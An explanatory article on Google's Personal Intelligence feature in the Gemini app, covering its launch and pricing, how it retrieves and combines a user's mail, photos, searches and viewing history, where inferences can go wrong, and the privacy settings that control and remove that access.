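# Google's Personal Intelligence: how Gemini uses a person's mail, photos, searches and viewing history

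## What did Google launch on 14 January 2026?

Personal Intelligence lets Google's AI products use a person's data from several Google apps to answer their questions. Google launched it on 14 January 2026 in the Gemini app, its AI assistant, as a beta, a public release that is still being tested. If a user asks for tire recommendations, for example, Gemini can take into account the car in their photos and email and the kind of trips they take. The feature is off until the user switches it on, and in January 2026 only paying subscribers in the United States could do so. By late November, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence* page, the beta was open to adults worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

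### The assistant, the models and the search engine

Google uses the name Gemini for both an assistant and the models that run it. The assistant, called the Gemini app, takes requests in ordinary language on the web and on phones. Google first released it in 2023 under the name Bard. Each Gemini model is a very large mathematical function that Google trains on huge amounts of text and other data to generate replies to the input it receives. The model has no access to a user's inbox unless other software places parts of that inbox in the input.

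Models read text and images in small units called tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The context window is the most tokens a model can read at once, counting the question, the earlier conversation and any accompanying documents. Gemini 3, the model series behind the app at launch, has a context window of 1 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, which is enough for several long novels. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's paper on the feature, says that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude", meaning a hundredfold or more. Google's software therefore has to choose what the model reads, a step the company calls context packing.

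AI Mode is the part of Google Search that answers in conversation instead of listing links. It began as an experiment in March 2025, when Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* described it as a way to get AI-written responses, ask follow-up questions and find links to web pages. Personal Intelligence was not in AI Mode when it launched on 14 January, but Google promised it "soon" and added it on 22 January.

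### The announcement

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the feature on social media, describing it as an answer to "a top request from our users" (Lokmat Times, *Google introduces Personal Intelligence in Gemini*, 2026). Josh Woodward, the vice president who oversees the Gemini app, gave more detail in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), naming four sources that a user could connect in a single tap: Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search.

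Those four names cover much more than four apps, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini rolling out ‘Personal Intelligence’ beta that uses Gmail* (2026). Gmail is connected as part of Google Workspace, the company's office suite, which also includes Calendar and Drive. The Search connection includes Shopping, News, Maps, Flights and Hotels, and the YouTube connection includes the user's watch history. Someone who tapped once, expecting to share only email, photos and a few searches, also gave Gemini access to their appointments, stored documents and saved activity in Maps.

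Every connection was off by default, and users could choose which apps to connect. Fortune (2026) reported that even with the feature on, Gemini would use personal data only when the system determined that it would help.

Woodward's main example came from his own visit to a tire shop. While standing in line, he realized he did not know the tire size for his family's 2019 Honda minivan, so he asked Gemini. He conceded that any chatbot could have looked up the size, but Gemini also suggested one kind of tire for daily driving and another for all-weather conditions, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos, and added ratings and prices. When he needed the license plate number at the counter, Gemini read it from a picture in Photos. It also identified the van's exact trim by searching Gmail. Woodward also described a spring-break plan that drew on the family's past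 trips and proposed an overnight train journey, with board games for the ride.

These anecdotes all come from the man who runs the product. Neither his post nor Venkatachary's paper gives a figure for how often such answers are correct, though both include warnings about errors.

The prompts that Google suggested to new users show how it expected people to use the feature. Some of those that 9to5Google collected were practical, such as planning a weekend in a given city around things the user likes. Others were more personal questions, such as what hobby to take up, what positive pattern stands out in the user's life lately, or what completely different career might suit them. One was a request for five YouTube channels to match the user's cooking style, based on grocery receipts in Gmail, past searches and viewing history. These prompts fit what Robby Stein, a Google vice president of product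 for Search, had told a podcast shortly before the launch. Gizmodo's *Google's Plan to Win the AI Race* reported his view that most people come to AI products for advice and recommendations more than for general facts. Stein saw "a huge opportunity for our AI to know you better", since advice improves with knowledge of the person asking.

### Who could get it, and at what price

The rollout took about a week. Android Authority's *Personal Intelligence just supercharged Gemini* (2026) told subscribers who could not find the feature that it might not have reached their account yet. Users had to be in the United States, use a personal Google account and pay for Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra. The feature launched only in English, according to Google's posts that day, collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026). The minimum age was 18, according to Google's help page in March 2026, before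 the company opened the feature to free users.

Google AI Pro cost $19.99 a month on Google's early 2026 price list. Google AI Ultra cost $249.99 a month, the price announced in May 2025 in *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025). Both prices covered more than Personal Intelligence. Pro came with two terabytes of storage and higher limits on image generation, among other things, while Ultra added YouTube Premium, 30 terabytes of storage and Google's most capable models. A cheaper plan, AI Plus, reached the United States only in late January, according to Android Central's *Google is finally bringing a cheaper AI Plus subscription to the US*, so $19.99 a month was the lowest US price for access on launch day. In May 2026, Google cut the top Ultra plan to $200 a month and introduced a second Ultra plan at $100 (Google, 2026).

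Subscribers could use the feature in the Gemini app on the web, Android phones and iPhones, with any of the models in the app's menu. In March 2026, according to Google's help page, it still did not work in spoken conversations in Gemini Live, image generation, the customized assistants called Gems, or the version of Gemini inside the Chrome browser.

Personal Intelligence was not available for work and school accounts, though many of their users already had a simpler feature. In May 2025, Google had made its office apps generally available inside Gemini for business customers (Google, 2025). If their administrator allowed it, employees could ask Gemini to find or summarize items in Gmail, Docs, Drive, Calendar, Keep and Tasks.

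Woodward explained the narrow start as a way to learn from a limited group, and promised the free tier and more countries later.

### From fetching to combining

By January 2026, Google's assistant had been able to read some personal data for more than two years. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) announced "extensions" that let Bard find material in Gmail, Docs and Drive, and look things up in Maps, YouTube, Flights and Hotels. For example, a user could ask Bard to find a résumé with a certain title in Drive and summarize it in a paragraph. In the later Gemini app, a user could tag a source in the request, such as typing "@Gmail" to find flight details.

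Personalization, meaning adapting answers to the person, came later and separately. On 13 March 2025 Google began an experiment with Search history. Users chose "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu and gave permission. *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) explained that the model then examined each prompt to determine whether past searches would improve the reply, and could show which sources it had used. Citron promised that Photos and YouTube would follow "in the coming months", and they were added ten months later as part of Personal Intelligence. The experiment was more widely available than its successor. It was open to free users in more than 45 languages and most countries, though, like its successor, it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

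In August 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* introduced a setting that lets Gemini learn a user's preferences from past chats. For example, a person who has often discussed a comic book might get a party theme based on its hero. Google turned that setting on by default. Five months later, it left the use of mail, photos, searches and viewing history off by default.

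Google claimed that Gemini had moved from retrieving information to reasoning about it. On its help page, the company said Gemini used to be good at finding information in a person's apps and could now connect and understand information across them. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) described an old assistant that could fetch "an email here, a photo there" but not reason across them. According to a footnote in Woodward's post, people who had connected apps before the launch kept those connections with "limited features, like basic information retrieval". If they began to set up Personal Intelligence, the old connections switched off and they chose again which apps to connect.

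In 2023, Pinsky had already advertised help that spanned several apps. In his example, Bard would plan a trip to the Grand Canyon by finding the dates that suited everyone in Gmail, then looking up flights, hotels, directions to the airport and videos of things to do. Only the dates were personal information, and the user had told Bard where to find them. In Google's 2026 demonstration, the request was just "Recommend tires for my car", and the software had to infer that the answer might depend on details of the vehicle in one app and on habits visible in another.

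The 2025 experiment had already automated that kind of judgment for a single source. Personal Intelligence applied it to several private collections at once, including photographs, and let the model combine what it found. This changes what a user can ask for, though parts of Woodward's story do not depend on it. Reading a license plate from a picture is retrieval, which the older connection to Google Photos was meant for. Choosing tires based on family holidays is new, and it is also where a wrong inference can do harm, because a shopper can check a plate number against the van but has no such check on a guess about how the family drives.

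### The data Google already had

Woodward called it "a key differentiator" that the data "already lives at Google", so users need not send sensitive material elsewhere to get a personal assistant. Connecting Gmail to Gemini does not expose a person's email to another company, but it does let Google use that email in a new way and combine it with records the person may have thought of as separate.

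Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) referred to an "extensive digital paper trail", and Fortune judged that other AI companies might struggle to match the data Google holds through its popular products.

Google's rivals were also trying to connect their assistants to personal data. Neowin's *ChatGPT now integrates with Google Apps, Microsoft Teams, Dropbox, and more* reported that from August 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT could connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, at first for Pro subscribers, and consult them without being told to. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a product, since retired, that gave the same tier unprompted updates based on chats and connected apps. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant a long-term memory, and in October its *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced that test users could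 search across Outlook, OneDrive, Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and Google Contacts. Anthropic had just launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works in a user's files, when Google launched Personal Intelligence. Apple's personalized Siri was late and would ship only in September 2026, on models built with Google's Gemini.

Gmail gave Google less of an exclusive advantage than the launch post implied, because users could already connect the same inbox to ChatGPT or Copilot. The Google services that OpenAI and Microsoft named in their announcements held mail, appointments, contacts and files. They did not include search history, YouTube viewing or Google Photos, which show a person's interests, how they spend their evenings and where they have travelled. A rival would have needed Google's cooperation as well as the user's consent to get those records, whereas Google needed only consent,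 which users could give with one tap.

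## How does Gemini find and combine facts from a person's apps?

When a request seems to call for personal information, Google's software searches the apps the user has connected and adds a small amount of what it finds to Gemini's input before Gemini replies. The main public account of this process is Venkatachary's January 2026 paper, which outlines the system but leaves out most of the engineering.

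### The model

The model interprets the request, chooses what to look for and writes the answer. Venkatachary says Gemini 3 is better at understanding personal material, such as how the people in a user's life are related and what the user's visual tastes are. A single document rarely states either. An email signed "Mom" shows who the user's mother is, but to work out that two people are cousins, the model may have to combine a wedding invitation, a photo caption and a thread about a grandmother's birthday.

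Personal Intelligence still works with every model in the Gemini app's menu, according to Google's feature page, but that menu has changed several times since the launch. In January 2026, "Fast" and "Thinking" both used Gemini 3 Flash, while "Pro" used Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Release Notes*. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February, 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash in July.

AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app from 13 October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Three more Gemini 4 models arrived in November. According to a Google post copied in early December by Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, Hydrogen was open to everyone in the app, Neon to Pro and Ultra subscribers, and Carbon to Ultra subscribers only.

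These models differ in strength. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) calls Carbon Google's most capable model, while *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (Gizchina, 2026) says Hydrogen is designed for speed over deep reasoning. In October, Google removed free users' ability to switch models and left them one option, "Auto" (Li, 2026, *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*). Two people with similar inboxes can therefore put the same question to quite different models, depending on what they pay. It is unclear how much this matters for personal questions, because the January paper predates the Gemini 4 series.

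### The Personal Intelligence engine

Venkatachary's diagram shows products such as the Gemini app at the top and the user's data, in Gmail, Photos and other apps, at the bottom. It places the model and new software that Google calls the Personal Intelligence engine between them. The model requests information from the engine, which fetches it from the apps "with user permission".

Google built the engine to retrieve data from several sources at once, which is hard because the sources have little in common. An email has a sender, a date and a body of text. A photo is a grid of pixels, usually with a date and often with a location. A viewing history is a list of titles and times. The engine has to find the relevant items in each collection and return them in a form that one model can read together.

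Because the engine is separate from the model, the same engine can serve the Gemini app and Google Search, and Google can offer a new model without rebuilding the connection to every app. Ordinary software can also enforce permissions. If a user has not connected Google Photos, the engine can block a search of it, even if the model generates a request for one.

### Tool calls

A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format and sends to another program. The model pauses while the program does the work and returns a result, which the software adds to the model's input. The model then either writes its answer or makes another call. Google has not published the format of the calls that Gemini sends to the engine, but a call for a travel question might specify Gmail as the source, "hotel reservation" as the search terms and the past three months as the period.

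Unlike a search box, Gemini can base one search on the result of another. For example, it can find out which hotel a person has booked, then look for restaurants nearby. If the first search finds a flight to Denver but no hotel, the model can try again with "apartment" or "check-in". Venkatachary writes that the model runs its searches "agentically", meaning that it chooses each step based on the task instead of following a fixed script.

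Google had already used the technique in Gemini Agent, an experimental tool it released to Ultra subscribers in the United States in November 2025, two months before Personal Intelligence. According to Google's release notes, the tool broke a task into smaller steps and used apps such as Gmail or Calendar when the task required them.

However well the model plans its calls, each one returns only what the search behind it finds. Gemini's answer therefore depends a good deal on how the engine matches a question to an email that may share no words with it.

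### Dense retrieval

Keyword search finds items that contain the words of the query. It works well for a surname or a booking number, but poorly when the user and the document use different words. For example, someone who asks "Where am I staying?" may need an email with the subject line "Your reservation at the Harbor Inn is confirmed".

Dense retrieval searches by meaning instead. A model converts the query and each item into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the search returns the items whose numbers are closest to the query's.

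Venkatachary writes that the engine's retrieval builds on Google's research in search and dense retrieval, such as Gemini Embeddings. He doesn't say that the feature uses this model, but the research explains the method. In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained a Gemini model to produce embeddings. Their model computes a list of numbers for each token in a text, using the words on both sides of it. It then averages those lists and converts the average into a list of 3,072 numbers. A five-word question and a two-page email end up as lists of the same length, so a computer can compare them directly.

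Lee and colleagues compare embeddings by cosine similarity. For a query q and an item d, the formula is:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

To get the top of the fraction, we multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. To get the bottom, we multiply their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If we picture each list as an arrow, the score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

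A toy case with two numbers per item shows the calculation. Suppose the query "Where am I staying?" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the hotel's email (0.8, 0.6) and a shopping newsletter (1, 0). All three lists have a length of 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 each time and only the top matters:

- Hotel email: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Newsletter: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The hotel email scores higher and comes first in the results, although it does not contain the word "staying".

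The method is also fast, because software can compute the embeddings of stored items in advance and needs a new one only for the query. Comparing a query with 55,000 embeddings of 3,072 numbers each takes about 170 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

Training determines which texts count as similar. Lee and colleagues first trained their model to match a vast number of titles from the web with their passages. They then used smaller sets of examples, each pairing a query with a passage that answers it and a "hard negative", a passage that looks relevant but does not answer it. This training raises the query's score for the right passage and lowers it for the wrong ones. An inbox can contain many hard negatives. For example, a search for "my hotel" could easily return a booking confirmation, a discount offer from the same hotel or a notice cancelling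 the booking, because all three are about the same place.

XOR-Retrieve is a public test of how well a model finds answers in English encyclopedia articles to questions written in various languages. The first 5,000 tokens of the model's results contained the answer for 90% of questions, compared with 66% for Gecko, an earlier Google model. For the other 10%, an assistant that read only those tokens would have lacked the fact it needed. The test does not measure Personal Intelligence, and personal mail may well be harder to search than an encyclopedia because it contains many near-identical messages that differ only in a date or a status.

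The 2025 model works only on text, so Google needs another way to search photos. It could use a second model that embeds images, or attach a written description to each picture and search the descriptions. The January paper does not say which method Google uses.

### Context packing

After a good search, Gemini still has to fit the personal data into its context window. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume 500 tokens for an average email and 1,000 for a photo.

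| | Emails | Photos | Total tokens | Share of a 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 40,000 (20 million tokens) | 15,000 (15 million tokens) | 35 million | 35 windows |
| Selection for one question | 40 (20,000 tokens) | 10 (10,000 tokens) | 30,000 | 3% |

The emails alone would fill about 30,000 pages, based on the figure of 1,500 pages per million tokens on a Google help page. This is still a small account by the January paper's standards. The selection in the second row leaves out more than 99.9% of the tokens, and the answer depends on whether it includes the right ones.

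Venkatachary says context packing helps to "dynamically identify and synthesize appropriate pieces of information". "Identify" refers to the selection in the table, while "synthesize" suggests that the software also condenses what it selects. Most of a hotel's confirmation email is cancellation terms, offers and legal text. Someone looking for dinner nearby needs only the hotel's name, its address and the dates, which might come to 30 tokens. Condensing forty emails to that size would reduce 20,000 tokens to 1,200.

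Selecting and summarizing can both lose important information. The selection might include the original booking but omit a later email that moved it to another hotel, or a summary might keep the address but drop the note that check-in closes at ten. The model has no sign that anything is missing, so it can still answer confidently. Venkatachary acknowledges that the system may fail to retrieve all the relevant information.

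Subscribers get larger context windows than free users. As of May 2026, Google listed 32,000 tokens for people without a plan, 128,000 for AI Plus and 1 million for AI Pro and Ultra. The selection in the table would fill 94% of the free window, leaving little space for the conversation. If those limits also apply to personal data, Gemini will have to answer free users from fewer or shorter excerpts.

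Even with newer models, Gemini still has to select which data to read. Gizchina reported that Hydrogen can read up to 1 million tokens, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) gives the same limit for Neon. Gemini 3 had that limit in January, and the typical inbox has had most of a year to grow since then.

### What Google has not disclosed

The January paper names these parts but does not explain how Google built them. For example, it does not describe the index, the stored structure that makes a large collection quick to search. Google probably computes embeddings ahead of time, since computing them for tens of thousands of items after each question would be slow, but the paper does not confirm this. It also does not say how soon a new email becomes searchable, which would matter to a traveler whose flight changed an hour ago.

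It also does not explain how the engine ranks what it finds. Similarity of meaning cannot be the only criterion, because a hotel booking from 2019 may match the query as closely as one for next week. The engine presumably weighs dates as well. It also needs a rule for cases in which two sources disagree, such as a calendar entry and an airline's email that give different departure times, but Venkatachary does not describe one.

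The paper also leaves open whether Google keeps a lasting profile of each user. The system could work out each time that someone is a vegetarian with two children, or it could store that conclusion and reuse it. The phrase "in real-time" suggests the first, but other passages fit the second. In one imagined example, the model already understands that a user loves coffee shops when they ask about a trip to Australia. Storing a conclusion would save time, but a mistaken one could affect many later answers before anyone noticed.

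Google has published no error rates for the separate stages, so nobody outside the company can tell which one fails more often. A wrong answer looks the same to the user whether the search missed an email or the model misread it, but the two errors need different fixes.

### The choice between a fast answer and a personal one

Searching several apps takes time, so Google does not do it for every question. Venkatachary says the system separates general queries from complex personal ones and answers the general ones faster. The app may display "Personalizing" or "Personal Intelligence" while the model retrieves and reasons about information for a personal request. At launch, people using the "Thinking" or "Pro" options could press "Answer now" to get a response sooner.

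Gemini examines the prompt to determine whether the user's custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help, according to Google's feature page. This is easy when the user asks for the height of Mount Fuji, which is the same for everyone, or for a booking number, which only their own records can supply. It is harder when they ask "What should I cook tonight?", because a popular recipe would be a reasonable reply, and so would one that uses the vegetables on yesterday's grocery receipt.

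If the system treats a personal question as general, the user quickly gets a generic answer and may never learn that a useful email existed. Treating a general question as personal makes the user wait longer, and an irrelevant fact may shape the reply.

Venkatachary's longer-term aim is for personal information to serve as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction". The system would then have to determine how much weight to give personal facts for each question, whereas at present it can leave personal data out of many answers.

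Thinking levels, which Google gave all users in October 2026, are a separate control that sets how much effort the model puts into a reply. A user can choose a high level for a question that doesn't use their personal data, such as a mathematics problem.

### Restaurants near the hotel

Venkatachary's main example is the request "Plan a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel." The list below reconstructs the steps from his description. In it, "lookup" means finding a fact in a record, and "inference" means drawing a conclusion that isn't in any record.

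1. The model works out which personal details the task requires: the hotel reservation, the flight's arrival time, past dining and places the user has saved. (Inference)
2. It searches recent emails for the trip and finds the hotel and the dates. (Lookup, with some inference if the inbox contains more than one trip)
3. It finds the arrival time, since a traveler who lands at ten at night cannot use a restaurant that closes at nine. (Lookup)
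4. It searches for earlier restaurant reservations and saved places. (Lookup)
5. From these, and possibly from photos, past chats, searches and YouTube history, it estimates what the user likes. (Inference)
6. It finds restaurants close to the hotel. The paper passes over this step, which needs public information as well as personal data. (Lookup)
7. It weighs the candidates against the user's tastes and schedule, and writes the list. (Inference)

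The fifth step is the least certain. Five bookings at Thai restaurants may show that the user loves Thai food, or only that there is a Thai restaurant next door to their office. An error there does limited damage, because the list will still contain places to eat near the right hotel. An error in the second step is much worse. If the model picks up a cancelled booking, the user will get a list for the wrong neighborhood even if every later step is correct.

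A long chain of steps also carries a considerable risk of error. If each of the seven steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would go right only about 70% of the time. The 95% is made up, and a model that checks its own work could recover from some mistakes. Google's example doesn't show how reliable the system is, because the paper describes what the system is meant to do and doesn't include an actual answer.

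### The minivan

Woodward's visit to the tire shop is closer to a real test because he reports what Gemini gave him. The table lists each part of that help separately.

| What Gemini supplied | Where it came from | Lookup or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tire size | Published specifications | Lookup |
| The family's road trips to Oklahoma | Google Photos | Lookup of places and dates, then inference that these were road trips |
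| One tire for daily driving, another for all-weather conditions | The trips, combined with general knowledge about tires | Inference |
| Ratings and prices | Public product information | Lookup |
| License plate number | A picture in Google Photos | Lookup, once the model has identified the right car |
| Trim level | Gmail | Lookup if an email names the trim, otherwise inference |

The tire recommendation has the weakest support in the data. Photos taken in Oklahoma can show that the family was there, and a series of stops along a highway would suggest that they drove, but the photos do not show whether they took the minivan or a rental car. Even if they took the minivan, a few long trips do not establish a need for all-weather tires, which depends on the season, the route and how the family drives for the rest of the year. The suggestion was sensible, but Gemini relied on old photos for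 information that a good salesperson might have asked for.

To find the license plate number, the model has to choose the right photo and then read the characters. Choosing the photo is harder because the library may include photos of rental cars, neighbors' cars and the family's previous car, and the words "license plate" would match all of them. To narrow the search, the model needs a detail from elsewhere, such as the make of the car from earlier in the conversation, so combining sources makes even this simple lookup more reliable.

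The trim level may also matter for the first row of the table, because carmakers often fit different wheels to different trims of the same model. "2019 Honda minivan" may therefore not be enough to determine the tire size. In Woodward's account, the question about size came first and the trim came up only at the counter. He does not say whether Gemini used the trim to check the size it had already given him.

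## What must a user switch on, and how can it be switched off?

To use Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, a person must connect at least one data source and keep several older Google settings on. Other Google products also use those settings, so using the feature may require allowing data collection well beyond Gemini.

### What each source supplies

Users could connect four sources at launch. By November 2026 there were six, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*.

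| Source | What Gemini can draw on | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Emails, appointments, files and notes in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet | Since launch |
| Google Photos | Photos and videos, and conclusions about the people and places in them | Since launch |
| YouTube | The videos a person has watched and searched for | Since launch |
| Search services | Saved activity in Search (including AI Mode and the Discover feed), Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News | Since launch |
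| Contacts | Phone numbers, addresses and birthdays from Google Contacts and the user's device | By June 2026 |
| Google Wallet | Payment methods, items saved in Wallet and information about linked financial accounts | By November 2026 |

In June, Google offered Contacts only to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, and only in English, but these limits no longer appear in the November list. Wallet, the bigger addition, includes account information that a person has linked through services such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other apps.

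In October 2026, the Japanese technology site HelenTech reported in *Gemini のパーソナルインテリジェンス、マップの保存済みスポットとカレンダーの予定を組み合わせた提案が可能に* that Gemini could now combine saved places and Maps searches with Calendar appointments. Maps had been on Google's list since at least March, so the change may be more in how Gemini uses the data than in what it can read. Timeline, the Maps record of where a person has been, is not included.

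Connecting an app also gives Gemini access to data added later. If someone connects Gmail today, Gemini can access the emails that arrive next year, including any about their health or religion.

### The settings behind the connections

Keep Activity is the most important setting because the other connections depend on it. It saves a person's Gemini chats, uploads, feedback and general location to their Google Account. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company deletes this record after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, and uses it to improve its services, including by training AI models. Anoni.net's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which draws on Google's help pages, found that the setting is on by default for adults with personal accounts.

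When Keep Activity is off, Connected Apps do not work on the web, iPhones or smartwatches. On Android, only four work: Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities, which controls things like alarms. These exceptions suggest that requiring Keep Activity is at least partly a policy choice, since Gemini can place a call without a saved chat history and could presumably look up a hotel booking without one too.

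Google is now changing this setting. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported on 17 November that people worldwide would get separate controls for chat history and AI training over the following weeks. If Connected Apps depend only on the history control, users will be able to use Personal Intelligence without letting Google train on their chats. But Google will now store the chats of people who keep no history for around two months, up from 72 hours.

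Web & App Activity saves what a person does in Google's services, such as their searches. In March 2026, Google required this setting to be on for any personalization based on Search services. Google has since begun moving the saved activity to a new setting, which *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* describes, and the requirement presumably will apply to that setting instead.

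According to How to IT's *Googleの検索サービス履歴の設定* (2026), a Japanese guide to the change, the new setting can store more than the old one, including media such as Google Lens images and voice search recordings. Google turned media saving on by default for accounts that already had Web & App Activity on. A person who switched on Web & App Activity in the spring to get better answers from Gemini could therefore find in the fall that Google was keeping recordings of their voice. The two settings are now separate, so once an account has moved, turning off the old one no longer stops Google from saving searches. On 30 November, Google introduced a way to keep this history while opting out of AI training (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026).

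Gemini can use a person's YouTube viewing habits only if YouTube History is on. To connect Gemini to Gmail, Calendar or Drive, the user must turn on "Smart features in other Google products", which lets Google use Workspace content outside Workspace.

Google Photos requires users to switch on the most settings. In March, users had to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the faces in them, and mark which face was their own. They also had to turn on "Estimate missing locations", which estimates where a picture was taken when the file doesn't record it. By matching the user's face with places and times, Google can infer where that person has been. Google explains that Face Groups also lets people ask for pictures of someone by name or by a saved relationship, such as "my sister". Google's software may also infer the ages and locations of the people in a user's top face groups, according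 to its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*.

How much a person has to switch on depends on their earlier choices. Someone who has always left these settings on may only need to connect the apps. A more cautious user who wants Gemini to know about family road trips, as in Woodward's tire example, might have to turn on Keep Activity, Face Groups and estimated locations, then identify their own face, before connecting Photos. In November, Google was less specific, telling users that they "may need to turn on other settings", such as Face Groups and smart features.

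These settings stay on until the user turns them off. If a person turns on YouTube History so that Gemini can use it, then disconnects YouTube from Gemini a month later, YouTube keeps recording what they watch.

### Connecting and disconnecting apps

During setup, Google gives users three options: "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". They can change their choice later in the app's settings, under Personal Intelligence and then Connected Apps.

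"Choose apps" gives less control than its name implies. Workspace has only one switch, so a person cannot connect their calendar to Gemini without also connecting their email. Likewise, someone who wants restaurant suggestions based on saved places in Maps has to connect their saved searches too.

People can also connect an app without opening the settings. If a user types "@" and picks an app that isn't connected, Google says Gemini will either connect it or ask for permission. Anyone who uses the shortcut should check the settings afterwards.

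Disconnecting an app stops Gemini from looking up personal data there, with some exceptions. Gemini can still use public information from Search, Maps and YouTube, such as opening hours or a public video. It can also use contact details from a person's phone if a separate setting, "Save contact info from your devices", is on. If a user pastes an email into a chat, Gemini can use that email whether or not Workspace is connected.

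Memory, the setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats, has its own switch. In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, the writer chose to leave memory on but keep the apps disconnected. This limits Gemini to what the user has told it, though old chats may contain facts it found in an app that was connected at the time.

Other Google products have their own controls. AI Mode uses the Connected Content Apps setting, and Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, describes an opt-out for advertising. The Gemini features inside Gmail, such as email summaries, are also controlled separately. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found no single switch for them and warned that disabling them also removes other features.

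Turning off Keep Activity is the quickest way to cut off Gemini's access to all six sources, but when the user turns it back on, Google restores access to every app that was connected before. A user who wants to end that access permanently has to disconnect each app individually.

### Controls for a single chat

A user can turn off Personal Intelligence for one conversation from the Tools menu in the text box. Gemini then does not use their connected apps, past chats or saved instructions. Personalization stays off if the user returns to that chat later, but every new chat starts with it on.

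If a user turns personalization off halfway through a conversation, Gemini can still read the earlier part, including any personal facts it has already mentioned. Someone who wants a neutral answer about which car to buy, for example, should start a new chat and turn personalization off before asking.

If a personalized answer goes wrong, the user can choose "Try without personalization" to have Gemini write it again without the personal data. The user can also compare the two answers to see whether the data mattered. If both recommend the same restaurant, for example, the data probably made little difference.

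Neither control keeps the chat itself private. Google still saves a chat when personalization is off, and Gemini can use it to personalize a later one. A person who asks about a medical symptom with the switch off may see the subject come up again a week later. To prevent that, they need a temporary chat, which Gemini does not use for personalization and Google does not use to train its models. Under the October 2026 notice, Google kept temporary chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers could still see them for safety.

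Users can also correct Gemini in ordinary language. Woodward gave the example of a parent whose photos show them at a golf course only because their son plays, and who can tell Gemini "I don't like golf". The correction gives Gemini another statement to consider, but it doesn't remove the golf photos. If the correction is recorded only in a past chat, deleting that chat could bring the mistake back.

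The memory summary is a better place to make corrections that should last. Google describes it as a record of what Gemini understands about a person, which eligible users can read, edit and delete. They can open it in the settings or ask Gemini, "What do you know about me?" The summary shows that Google stores at least some of Gemini's conclusions, which the January paper left unclear. The notice does not specify how many of them come from connected apps.

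### Removing one fact

Suppose a user turned down a job offer in Denver, but Gemini still suggests apartments there. The offer letter is in Gmail, and the user discussed the move with Gemini in two chats. Google tells people in this position to delete all the chats that contain the information and disconnect the app it came from.

If the user only disconnects Workspace, Gemini can no longer search for the letter but can still draw on the two chats that mention Denver. If the user only deletes the chats, the letter stays in Gmail, and Gemini may find it again the next time they ask about housing or work. Its reply would then mention Denver in a new chat.

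In practice, the user may need a few more steps than Google lists:

1. Ask Gemini where it got the idea. Google says that Gemini will try to explain which connected sources it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't. The answer is only a starting point, since the interview may also be in Calendar and the user's apartment searches in Search services.
2. Disconnect every app that contains the fact. It is safer to do this before deleting the chats, because any question asked in between could lead Gemini to copy the fact into a new one.
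3. Delete all the chats that mention Denver, including the one from step 1.
4. Check the memory summary and saved instructions. Google keeps instructions until the user deletes them.
5. Wait. When someone deletes or changes data in a connected app, Gemini's answers may not reflect it until days later.

To stop Gemini from using just one letter, the user has to disconnect Workspace and lose Gemini's help with all their email, appointments and files. The letter stays in the inbox, so Gemini can find it again if the user reconnects Workspace.

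The user could keep Workspace connected and delete the letter from Gmail, but they would also need to delete the replies, the calendar entry and any copy in Drive. If Gemini read only the live inbox, a deleted email would disappear from its answers at once. A lag of several days suggests that the system also relies on stored material, such as a search index or earlier conclusions, which Google updates later. A user who tests Gemini an hour after deleting the letter may therefore still hear about Denver, even if they deleted every copy.

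This procedure does not remove every copy. When Gemini carries out a user's tasks on a remote computer, it may save files there containing personal details from connected apps, which the user has to clear in the Task settings. If Gemini passed the Denver address to Maps for directions, Google keeps that record under the rules for Maps. If a human reviewer has already seen one of the chats, Google can keep the reviewed copy, detached from the user's account, for up to three years.

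## How does it work in Google Search's AI Mode?

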